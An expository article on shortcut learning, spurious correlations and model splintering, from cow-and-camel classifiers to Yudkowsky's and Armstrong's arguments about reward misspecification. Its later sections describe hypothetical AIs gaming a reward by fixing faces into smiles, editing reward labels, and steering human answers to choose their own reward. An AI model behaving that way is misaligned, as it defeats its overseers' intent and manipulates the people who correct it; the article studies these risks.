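# How learned models and written specifications treat co-occurring features as one category

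## What does it mean to treat co-occurring features as one category?

Machine learning fits a program to examples, called training data, instead of having someone write the rules by hand. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer the program should learn to give. The resulting program, called a classifier, takes a new input and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Deployment means using the classifier on inputs that nobody has labelled, often from a different place or a later time than the training data.

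A feature is any property of an input or an output, such as a water background, the shape of an animal, or the length of an answer. Features often occur together. Cows mostly stand on grass, and careful answers are mostly longer than careless ones. If two features almost always appear together in the training data, a classifier can score well while grouping them, which means treating them as one category, so that the presence of either counts as the presence of both. People who write rules also group features. An archivist who tells a clerk to file "animals on pasture" under cows has merged an animal with a place, and the instruction works until the clerk has to file a photograph of a camel in a meadow. This kind of error shows only when one feature appears without the other. Many groupings do no harm, and some pick out a real category.

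### Cows, camels and their backgrounds

The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a classifier learns to call green landscapes cows and beige ones camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) had already tested this idea on cows, though not camels, by giving photographs to a commercial image-recognition service. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow on an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows at the seaside.

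Suppose, then, an invented set of 100 training photographs, 95 with the usual background and 5 with the other.

| | Grass | Sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Camel | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

The designers want the answer to depend on the animal, so the animal's shape is the core feature. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in these photographs, but the designers don't want the answer to depend on it. The three cows on sand and the two camels on grass are conflict cases, inputs whose core and spurious features indicate different answers.

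A rule that looks only at the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 95 photographs right, an accuracy of 95%, but gets every conflict case wrong. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a spurious feature and fails when the link between that feature and the label breaks. If the classifier is used in a place where cows and camels each stand on grass half the time, its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as random guessing.

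An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem, because developers usually hold back a random part of their data for testing, and a random part of this collection would also show about 95 usual backgrounds in every hundred. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on the training data and on test data from the same source but fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network trained to tell stars from moons learned to use their position in the frame. At least two other rules, one based on shape and one on the number of white pixels, fit the pictures equally well, so no test on similar pictures could show which rule the network had learned.

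Worst-group accuracy is the standard measure for revealing this failure. The tester sorts the photographs by both label and spurious feature, which gives the four cells of the table, then computes the accuracy in each cell and reports the lowest. The background rule scores 100% in two cells and 0% in the other two, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A rule based on the animal's shape that gets nine in ten right on either background would score 90% overall, five points below the background rule, but its worst-group accuracy would be about 90%.

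Trained classifiers show the same gap in milder form. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, with 95% of waterbirds over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test pictures, weighted to match the training mix, but 60.0% in its worst group. However, worst-group accuracy can only be measured for groups that someone has identified. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stress that in medicine the patients a model fails are often unlabelled or not known in advance.

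### The formal definition, and the case it leaves out

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, define the two kinds of feature by conditional independence. Write *c* for the core feature, *s* for the spurious feature and *y* for the label. Then

- in training, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) ≠ P(*y* | *c*);
- in deployment, P(*y* | *c*, *s*) = P(*y* | *c*).

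Knowing the spurious feature in addition to the core feature helps predict the label during training but not in deployment.

Suppose the animal's shape in the photographs is sometimes hard to make out, so that it points to the right animal only nine times in ten, whatever the background. Then 54 of the 60 cows and 4 of the 40 camels look like cows, so a photograph with a cow-like shape shows a cow with probability 54/58, or 93%. That probability rises to 99.6% if the background is grass and falls to 42% if it is sand, which makes "camel" the better guess. The background also determines the better guess for camel-like shapes, so the most accurate rule for these data follows the background and ignores the shape. In a deployment where background and animal are unrelated, the probability for a cow-like shape stays at 93% on both grass and sand, and adjusting it for the background makes it wrong.

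The first condition fails in two situations. One is when the photographs are clear enough for shape alone to settle the label. The background then adds nothing even in training, so the definition does not count it as spurious, although a classifier could still rely on it. The other is when the two features correlate perfectly. If we remove the five conflict cases from the table and make every shape plain, shape and background match in all 95 remaining photographs, so neither adds anything to the other. This is the purest case of grouping, since the shape rule and the background rule agree on every training example, but the definition still does not count the background as spurious.

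Other definitions in the literature handle this case better. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines core and spurious features by their distribution given the label, rather than the label's distribution given the feature. A core feature has the same distribution in training and test, while a spurious feature's distribution changes. Whether grass is behind 95% or all of the cows in training, the background counts as spurious if grass is behind only half of the cows in the test data. Applying this definition requires knowing, or guessing, what the data will look like in deployment.

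*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) assumes the opposite of Tanaka and colleagues' first condition. The label depends only on the core feature, so the spurious feature is independent of the label given the core feature, and the paper measures how much a trained model relies on the spurious feature anyway. The test keeps the spurious part of an input, replaces the core part with an unrelated one, and checks whether the model's output still varies with the original label. With photographs of animals, that would mean pasting a random animal over each original one and checking whether the model's answers still vary with the original animal.

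The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) argues that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious, and that even a correlation with a coefficient of one can be. It counts a correlation as spurious when the input feature is not relevant to the intended task, so the classification depends on the designers' purpose. If they had wanted to sort the same animal photographs by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the animal the spurious one. That seems right, and it explains why no statistic computed from the training data alone can identify a shortcut. This definition is the most useful one for groupings because it covers perfectly correlated features and applies equally to written rules.

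### What may have happened inside the model

Suppose a classifier gets every conflict case wrong. Its answers merge animal and background, but they do not show whether it has lost the information that distinguishes the two or still has it and doesn't use it. To find out, researchers freeze the network and train a probe, a simple classifier, to recover a given feature from the network's activations. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and its activations are the values of those units.

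Sometimes the model does not represent the features separately. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on coloured shapes in which shape and colour matched perfectly, as if every triangle were red. Afterwards a probe recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers it recovered shape less well than from an untrained network, so training had suppressed, though not erased, a feature that predicted every label. A model with no trace of one feature is better thought of as an extreme case than as the normal one.

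Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, came close to that limit. They placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck, with the digit matching the vehicle in every training example. A probe for the vehicle then did about as well as a probe on a network trained only on the digits, which chose correctly between car and truck 61.4% of the time.

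A model can also represent both features but base its output on the wrong one. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the vehicles with a second handwritten digit, a 7 or a 9, the network still classified images by the top digit and scored 0% in its worst group, even though a probe could read the bottom digit from its activations with 99% accuracy. However, a probe also reached 92% on a network trained only on the top digits. Much of what a probe finds can come from general-purpose detectors of strokes and curves, so a high score alone is weak evidence that the network learned the feature from the training task. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a related pattern in which core and spurious features form distinct subnetworks, and the spurious feature stays represented even after the network has learned the core one well.

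Other models decide by combining the features. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's raw score for a label was close to the sum of two scores, one for the bird without its background and one for the background without the bird. To use invented numbers for the cow example, suppose a clear cow shape adds 2 points towards "cow" and sand takes away 3. The model then answers "camel", but if an unusually clear cow adds 4 points, it correctly answers "cow". Accuracy on conflict cases therefore falls between the extremes. A network that saw no conflict cases in training scored 38.4% in its worst group, and about 94% when the same birds were shown on plain grey. The network had already been trained on a large general collection of photographs, so some of its knowledge of birds may come from that earlier training.

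If the core feature is already present in the activations, changing how the last layer weights the existing features can be enough to make the model rely on it. Otherwise, the model has to learn the core feature, which requires examples in which the co-occurring features don't appear together.

### Where the correlation comes from

The simplest reason features co-occur is chance. From 1940 to 2000, the result of one Washington football game before each United States presidential election matched whether the party in the White House kept it, sixteen times in a row. The match then failed in 2004, 2012 and 2016. Coin flips would produce such a run about once in 65,000 attempts, but anyone who searches tens of thousands of sporting statistics should expect to find one, and a photograph has at least as many properties for a classifier to search. Testing on new examples from the same source quickly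 exposes a coincidence. Correlations with other origins pass this test because they also appear in the new examples.

Some features co-occur because of how people collect the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, the classifier could predict fairly well without learning much about the disease.

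Selection determines which cases get into the data. *DDB* (2025) gives the example of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits that researchers use to train classifiers for blond hair. Most of the blond people in it are women with long hair, so sex and hair length both predict the label. Sagawa and colleagues counted blond men in 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures.

These origins can overlap. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) treats spurious correlations in general as a product of selection among groups. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the correlation between cows and grass to selection, while Geirhos and colleagues attribute it to the natural habits of grazing animals. Both explanations can be true, since cows do live on grass and photographers may prefer to photograph them there.

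Finally, a shared cause produces a correlation that exists in the world as well as in the dataset. In the bird pictures, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a bird's build and abilities make it a waterbird and also put it on the water, so label and background are correlated although neither causes the other. Even a perfectly representative sample of the world's birds would show this correlation, and a larger dataset would not remove it.

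## When is a cluster of features a real category, and what happens when it splits?

The concept "bird" groups features that tend to occur together. Animals with beaks usually have wings, fly and build nests, and Tversky and Hemenway use this example in *Objects, parts, and categories* to explain how categories reflect structure in the world. Someone who sees only a beak can infer the wings. Most useful concepts work this way, so grouping features is not in itself a mistake for a learner. It is hard to tell which groupings will keep supporting such inferences in new cases, and psychologists and philosophers have proposed several tests.

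### Correlated attributes

In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that good categories give the most information for the least mental effort. They can do so because the properties of objects in the world are correlated. Wings, for example, occur with feathers more often than with fur. Rosch (1976) used a measure called cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a certain property.

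By this measure, grass is an excellent cue for cows. In the invented set of 100 animal photographs, 57 of the 59 pictures with grass show a cow, a cue validity of 97%. Correlation alone therefore cannot distinguish a category from a shortcut. But Rosch also says that categorising a thing means treating it as equivalent to other members "for purposes of that categorization". A cow and a sheep in a meadow are equivalent for sorting pictures by habitat, but not for veterinary care.

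Eliezer Yudkowsky deliberately built an example around this dependence in *Disguised Queries*, where a factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt. "Bleggs" are blue, egg-shaped, furry, flexible and opaque, while "rubes" are red, cube-shaped, smooth, hard and translucent. About 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium ore, and the other 2% contain palladium, as rubes do. A purple object that otherwise resembles a blegg doesn't fit the definition, but it contains vanadium 95% of the time, so the worker is usually right to put it in the blegg bin. Rosch and Mervis would call it a less typical member, because they hold that typicality depends on how many attributes an item shares with the rest of its category.

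Suppose an object looks like an ordinary blegg, but a scanner detects palladium inside. If the worker wants the metal, the object belongs with the rubes. But almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and those with palladium glow about as often as the others, so a worker who wants to predict whether this one will glow should treat it as a blegg. Whether it is useful to call the object a blegg depends on what someone wants to infer from the answer.

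This may be why it is hard to judge the output of clustering algorithms, which sort unlabelled data into groups. A teacher of data mining writes in the online notebook *Clustering* that students naturally ask how they can know whether the groups are good, and that it is very hard to give them a reasonable answer. Most other data-mining problems involve a prediction that one can check. Once somebody names what the groups are meant to predict, such as the metal or the glow, one can check how good the groups are too.

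### Mechanisms that hold features together

A correlation that has held so far may stop holding. The philosopher Richard Boyd (1991) defends a theory in which a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. In *NK≠HPC*, Magnus quotes a summary by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, in which the properties of a kind maintain and reinforce each other even when the environment changes.

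A cow's hooves and four-chambered stomach pass this test because they develop together from inherited genes and stay together if someone moves the cow to a beach. Grass is also causally connected to cows, because cows graze, but moving the cow breaks that connection. For bleggs, the answer depends on how they were made. If one machine inserts the vanadium and dyes the shell blue in the same step, colour will remain a good sign of the metal. If two suppliers happened to deliver blue shells and vanadium in matching quantities, counts of past bleggs would show the same correlation, but the next delivery could end it.

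This makes Boyd's test more useful than Rosch's for spotting shortcuts, because it directs attention to the changes that would break a correlation. But its scope is disputed. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that Boyd's theory is becoming the standard view although it neglects many kinds, and Magnus argues that the popular version differs from Boyd's own. How to count mechanisms is also unclear. A strict rule would split any cluster that depends on more than one, but several mechanisms usually maintain a kind together. Boyd's paper responds to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who challenged the enthusiasm for treating almost every kind, including social kinds, as natural. Categories such as "helpful answer" or "fair decision" are closer to these disputed cases than "cow" is.

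### Which regularities carry over

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even a perfect regularity doesn't settle what to expect next. He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before the date is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if the second statement is true, every emerald not examined by then is blue. Goodman answered that people are justified in projecting "green" because they have a long record of using that word, and others like it, in predictions. This describes human practice well, but it gives no reason why a machine without that record should generalise the same way.

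The AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* contains a newer version of the puzzle. The host, Daniel Filan, supposes that he has always wanted a high bank balance. His behaviour also fits wanting a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answers that we should ignore such a reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hints at it, just as people ignore "grue" when they study emeralds.

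Armstrong also describes a way to narrow down the possibilities with unlabelled data. For example, training pictures might show one handwritten zero above another, labelled "zero", or a one above another one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so hundreds of rules fit. If unlabelled pictures later show a zero above a one, then the top and bottom digits are the features that vary separately in practice. If the pictures instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, then the useful division is between the left and right halves. Unlabelled data can therefore show where a cluster splits, but people still have to say which part they meant by the label.

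### The argument of "Magical Categories"

A further difficulty is that people draw the boundaries of some categories, such as smiles and happiness, partly according to what they value. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed training fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes, that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise these expressions better than people do and such pictures would not fool it.

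The argument against this reply starts with the number of rules that fit a set of examples. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible pictures. Each rule sorts those pictures into smiles and non-smiles, and the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of the number of pictures. Each labelled picture eliminates half of the remaining rules, but even a billion labelled pictures would leave an astronomical number that fit every label. What a machine learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the examples equally well.

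Yudkowsky then imagines a training set with three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The machine is later shown a fourth smile and two molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the smile and a rule that accepts all three new objects would both classify every training example correctly. The machine's inductive bias determines which rule it follows, and the examples don't guarantee that this will be the right one according to people's preferences.

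Yudkowsky's next premise is that the examples carry no information about some of the relevant preferences. He cites Terri Schiavo, a woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece, however carefully labelled, would not teach a machine to judge her case, because nobody there was on life support and the labeller had no occasion to think about it. He argues that people overlook this gap because they apply their values without noticing, so it seems obvious to them that a molecular smiley face isn't a smile. He concludes that labelled examples from familiar situations cannot by themselves convey a category such as "good".

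Critics who revisited the essay after the arrival of large language models, which learn from human text, think that events have refuted much of it. The number of possible rules is weak evidence of which rules training favours, and trained networks generalise far more like people than that number suggests. When a language model is asked whether people want molecular smiley faces, its answer is no. Yudkowsky also ridiculed the idea of training a network to play chess from winning and losing games, yet the chess program Stockfish now uses a neural network, although one trained on positions rather than sequences of moves.

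The critics have the stronger argument about recognition, at least where the training data are varied. A network trained on almost no images of waterbirds on land classifies them poorly, but a model trained on a large share of human writing has had examples of painted smiles, false smiles and smiling statues. The Schiavo example holds up better, because people disagreed about her case and there was no settled human category for a model to learn. Defenders of the essay also point out that any system trained to give answers that human raters like would reject the smiley faces when asked. That answer would show that the system has learned the category, but not that its actions would aim at what the category is for.

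### Recognising a category and optimising for it

Yudkowsky then grants Hibbard a perfect recogniser of smiles and argues that the plan would still fail. While the machine is weak, it can only produce smiles by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces in permanent smiles, and the recogniser will correctly classify them all as smiles. The boundary of "smile" is in the right place, but smiling and being happy went together only as long as nobody could produce one without the other.

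Errors in the recogniser add another problem. Suppose it wrongly accepts one in a million of the objects that a machine could build. Someone using it to sort holiday photographs would probably never notice. But a search through a billion possible objects for the highest score would encounter about a thousand errors, and if even one of them scored higher than every real smile, the search would select it. A recogniser can therefore work well on typical cases, where its errors are rare, and still fail when a search optimises for its score, because the search can end on a single extreme case.

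Armstrong explains the difference in *Declustering, reclustering, and filling in thingspace* (2021) by contrasting existing things with possible ones. Among things that exist, "featherless biped with broad flat nails" picks out humans almost perfectly. Defining happy humans as those who smile and have raised levels of serotonin, dopamine and similar chemicals also works fairly well. But tiny toy robots with painted smiles and some hormones around their processors would fit these definitions too. People would hardly ever meet such a robot by chance, but an AI that maximised the number of "happy humans" under these definitions might do best by building huge numbers of them.

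A powerful system could also change which clusters exist. In another of Armstrong's examples, genetic engineering produces many new animals that live in cold climates, waddle on land and swim well. Most of them are mammals, and all of them, penguins included, can breed with each other. Penguins then belong to a tight new cluster, apart from the other birds, so by Rosch's standard it would be natural to stop calling them birds. A commenter on the essay replied that penguins are birds because they descend from birds, and no later breeding can alter their ancestry. Defining a category by its causal history resists this kind of change, but it helps less with happiness. As another commenter noted, molecular smiley faces copy human faces, so they also owe their form to humans.

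### From a splintered feature to a splintered reward

Armstrong calls the general problem model splintering. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, starts from the claim that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. Model splintering happens when these features stop occurring together, so that the label no longer applies as well. The primer's example is death. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain used to go together, and people could define death by the heart because it was easy to check. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest the surgeons for murder. Doctors now generally define death by the brain, and parliaments revise legal terms in similar ways.

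Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept past such a split while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. Sometimes only one extension makes sense. For example, the concept of energy changed when physicists adopted relativity, but it has a clear successor. Temperature has two successors, the quantity that physicists define and the sensation of feeling hot or cold, and the older use of the word does not determine which one a person should care about.

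Armstrong describes happiness as another bundle of features. It includes a feeling of well-being, smiles, the answer "I am happy" in a survey, certain chemicals in the brain, and things too obvious to mention, such as being a living creature with a continuous identity. People with paralysed faces can be happy without smiling, and a program that endlessly prints "I am happy" probably isn't happy. Someone who cannot form new memories is a harder case. If speakers only use the word to describe people, they can widen or divide its meaning as they find convenient. But if an AI's goal is to increase happiness, a definition that excludes people with such amnesia allows the AI to sacrifice their well-being to other goals.

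To show how such a goal can break down, Armstrong describes an AI that talks to people and then asks them to click either "happy" or "disappointed". Its reward, the number it learns to maximise, is 1 for a happy click and 0 otherwise. The AI first learns to detect whether people arrive in a good mood, which improves its predictions but gives it no reason to doubt that the reward is for clicks. It then learns to detect smiles, which match the reward almost perfectly in its existing data. The rewarded feature has now splintered, since the reward might be for clicks, smiles or a mixture of the two, but the reward itself has not splintered because all these candidates still favour the same behaviour.

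The reward splinters when the AI meets people who smile but leave before the survey, or bored people who click "happy" at random. It then matters which candidate the AI maximises. The AI's own actions can also cause the split. On AXRP, Armstrong describes pictures in which every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". The words stop matching the faces once the AI can edit the text.

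To measure how far a reward has splintered, Armstrong gives each candidate reward *r* a weight

f(*r*) = exp(−d(*r*, *R*) − c(*r*)),

where d(*r*, *R*) is the distance between the candidate and the reward *R* on the labelled data, and c(*r*) is the candidate's complexity. Simple candidates that fit the data get the most weight. Let m(*r*) be the highest expected value of *r* that any available policy can reach, a policy being a way of acting. The measure is then

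Σ f(*r*) m(*r*) − m(Σ f(*r*) *r*).

The first term is the weighted sum of the best values attainable for each candidate separately. The second is the best value that a single policy can attain for the weighted mixture. The difference is never negative, because no policy can beat any candidate's own best value. Suppose that clicks and smiles are the only candidates, each with a weight of 0.5, and that the AI has three policies.

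| Policy | Value for clicks | Value for smiles | Value for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue clicks | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pursue smiles | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best value for each candidate is 10, so the first term is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. The second term, the best value for the mixture, is 6, so the measure is 10 − 6 = 4. If a new policy yields 10 for both candidates, the second term rises to 10 and the measure falls to 0, because the AI no longer has to choose between them. The measure would also be 0 if the AI had only the compromise policy. If the AI then discovered the two one-sided policies, the measure would rise to 4 without any change in its reward data, so greater capability can be enough to splinter a reward.

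The result depends heavily on the weights. A candidate can fit all past data but reverse its sign tomorrow, like Filan's bank balance. If future values can range from −10 to 10, and the ordinary candidate and the reversed one each have a weight of 0.5, they cancel out in the mixture and the measure is 10. If their weights are 0.99 and 0.01, it is only 0.2. The penalty for complexity has to keep the weight on such reversed candidates small, and Goodman's puzzle applies to that penalty as well, because "green" would be the complicated term in a language whose basic colour words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen".

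### Being conservative, and asking people

Armstrong proposes that the AI act conservatively when the measure passes some threshold, choosing policies that do reasonably well under every candidate. One method he mentions on AXRP is to add the logarithms of the candidate rewards, which for two equally weighted candidates is equivalent to ranking policies by the product of their values. Suppose a fourth policy yields 14 for clicks and 1 for smiles. Its average of 7.5 is higher than the compromise policy's 6, but its product is 14 and the compromise's is 36, so the compromise ranks higher under the conservative rule. Adding logarithms makes it harder for a high value on one candidate to offset a very low value on the other.

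Conservative mixing fails when the candidate values are exact opposites. Filan points out that if one candidate is a high bank balance and the other a low one, no outcome is good by both standards, so no compromise is possible. Armstrong agrees, and calls the approach a placeholder rather than a full method. It also protects only the values on the list of candidates. If people care about a feeling but the list contains only clicks and smiles, a toy robot with a painted smile and a finger on the "happy" button does well on both without having the feeling.

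The other remedy is to ask people for more labels. Some well-supported candidates are hard to satisfy together, and ideally the AI would ask about the cases that best separate them, such as the person who smiled and left before the survey. This should work when people have a preference they haven't spelled out. Armstrong thinks asking is not enough when the preferences themselves are unsettled.

Armstrong also describes how asking people questions can fail as the AI becomes more capable. If the AI can choose between two questions whose answers would support very different rewards, and can predict both answers, it comes close to choosing its own reward and getting people to approve it. He suggests training the AI to prefer honest questions, using examples that people have labelled as manipulative or honest. But a sufficiently capable AI could get whichever answer it liked with questions that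 all counted as honest by those examples, and it could steer the labelling in the same way. He accepts that people would then have nothing left to teach it, and that it would have to extend their values by its own judgement, perhaps with extra conservatism. That is safe only if the AI has already learned to extend those values as people would want, which the questions were supposed to teach it.

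## Why does training merge features that appear together?

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce a loss, which measures how far those answers are from the labels. If two features agree on every training example, a rule that uses the first, a rule that uses the second and many rules that mix them all give the same answers, so they have the same loss. This happens with the cow and camel photographs when the conflict cases are removed, and adding a million more photographs of the same kind would not change it. In statistical terms, the intended rule is unidentifiable from the data.

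Training still produces one particular model, so the inductive bias of training must determine which rule that model follows. That bias depends on the starting weights, how each step changes them, and the network's design. In a very small model, we can calculate the result by hand.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the core feature and *x*₂ the spurious one. The correct answer is always *x*₁, but in training *x*₂ = *x*₁, so the prediction is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*₁. This is correct whenever the weights sum to 1, as with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4).

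Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss. With squared error, the change in a weight is proportional to the error times that weight's feature. Since the two features are equal, both weights change by the same amount at every step. Starting from zero, they stop at (0.5, 0.5). On a conflict case with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, the model therefore predicts 0.

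If the spurious feature is three times as large in training, so that *x*₂ = 3*x*₁, each step changes *w*₂ three times as much as *w*₁. A perfect fit requires *w*₁ + 3*w*₂ = 1, so training stops at (0.1, 0.3). The spurious feature now supplies 90% of the output, because its larger size increases both its weight and the value that the weight multiplies. On a conflict case with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −3, the prediction is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign, since the correct answer is 1.

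Designers sometimes add an L1 penalty, a term proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, because it tends to keep a few features and drop the rest. If the spurious feature *x*₂ is always three times the core feature *x*₁, the model can fit the data with a weight of 1 on the core feature alone or only 1/3 on the spurious feature alone, so training with the penalty drops the core feature. It would drop the spurious one if the core feature were larger. If the two are the same size, the penalty is the same for all non-negative weights that sum to 1.

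| Training data | What selects the weights | Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Output due to *x*₂ | Prediction on the conflict case (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₂ = *x*₁ | Gradient descent from zero | (0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0 |
| *x*₂ = 3*x*₁ | Gradient descent from zero | (0.1, 0.3) | 90% | −0.8 |
| *x*₂ = 3*x*₁ | Smallest L1 penalty | (0, 0.33) | 100% | −1 |

Conflict cases in the training data determine which weights are correct, but training learns from them slowly if they are rare. Suppose *x*₁ is always 1 or −1, and *x*₂ has the opposite sign in one example out of a hundred. Only the weights (1, 0) now fit every example, and gradient descent will eventually reach them. But the weights first move quickly to about (0.1, 0.3), and then approach (1, 0) about 280 times more slowly. If training stops in between, the model still gets the conflict cases wrong.

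### Simplicity bias

A deep network, which has several layers of units, has to compute its features, so nobody can look up their scale as they could for columns in a table. Some features are harder to compute than others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules, and researchers first valued it as an explanation of why large networks generalise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that it can also cause problems. They measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone.

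Their artificial inputs were mostly lists of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the two labels. Along each of the others, the labels alternated in five or seven bands, so separating them took several thresholds. Each number was enough to predict the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a number's values across examples, breaking its connection with the label. Shuffling the first number reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others together changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them. When the researchers removed the first number from the data, the same kinds of network learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples, so they were able to learn the complex features but didn't when a simple one was available.

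Networks can rely on the simpler feature even when it is less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to the simple number so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each seven-band number still predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the noisy number alone and got about 95% of test examples right. Their accuracy on the training examples was between 98% and 99.9%, so they probably memorised many of the examples that the noisy number got wrong instead of learning the bands.

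The paper also proves that, in a small version of the problem with one simple feature and one three-band feature, training a one-hidden-layer network makes the weights on the simple feature larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the input's length. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the theory to data with any number of additional complex features. They also found that models trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water, depended on only a few directions in their input.

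This extreme form of the bias may be specific to data in which the simple feature is predictive across the whole dataset. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that complex features kept some influence when the simple features were predictive only within certain subgroups. The paper compares the extreme case to a decision tree with a single question, and its own results to a tree with several levels. Most real shortcuts are probably closer to the subgroup case. A hospital's metal token, for example, can help only on scans that show it.

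### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias describes which feature a network comes to rely on, and gradient starvation is one explanation of why the others then stop improving. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a class in which every example has one feature and only some have a second. Either feature, when present, identifies the class perfectly, but the more frequent one slows the learning of the other. The paper demonstrates this with brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, where brightness starved the other features.

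The effect comes from cross-entropy, or logistic loss, the usual loss for classifiers. Let *m* be the margin, the network's score in favour of the correct label. For two labels, the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), and the example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^*m*). This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0, but falls to 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, once brightness alone has raised the margin to 5. The picture still shows the dog's shape, but it now contributes almost nothing to learning it. Similarly, the two-weight model stopped learning because its error reached zero while *w*₁ was still 0.1.

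*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives this a formal definition. It treats a feature as a pattern in how the network's outputs on the training examples vary together, with a strength *s*, and writes *z** for the trained network's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*₂*/d(*s*₁²) < 0,

which means that making feature 1 stronger reduces the final response to feature 2. The paper proves that this happens whenever feature 1 is the stronger of two slightly overlapping features. The proof assumes two labels and a network so wide that its output is effectively linear in its weights.

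In an accompanying experiment, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary between two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the points were shifted just enough for a straight line to separate the groups, the network learned an almost straight boundary that ignored the points' vertical position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard regularisation methods didn't restore the curve. According to the paper, starvation can also be useful when the dominant feature is as reliable in deployment as in training, because it keeps the network from learning weaker features that would only make it overfit.

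### Predictive features and available features

How predictive a feature is and how easy it is to learn are separate properties, but both usually vary at once in real datasets. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied them independently in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. Its availability is whatever makes a network more likely to use it than its predictivity justifies. They increased a feature's availability by multiplying it by a larger number, as in the two-weight example, or by passing the competing feature through extra random layers that the network had to undo.

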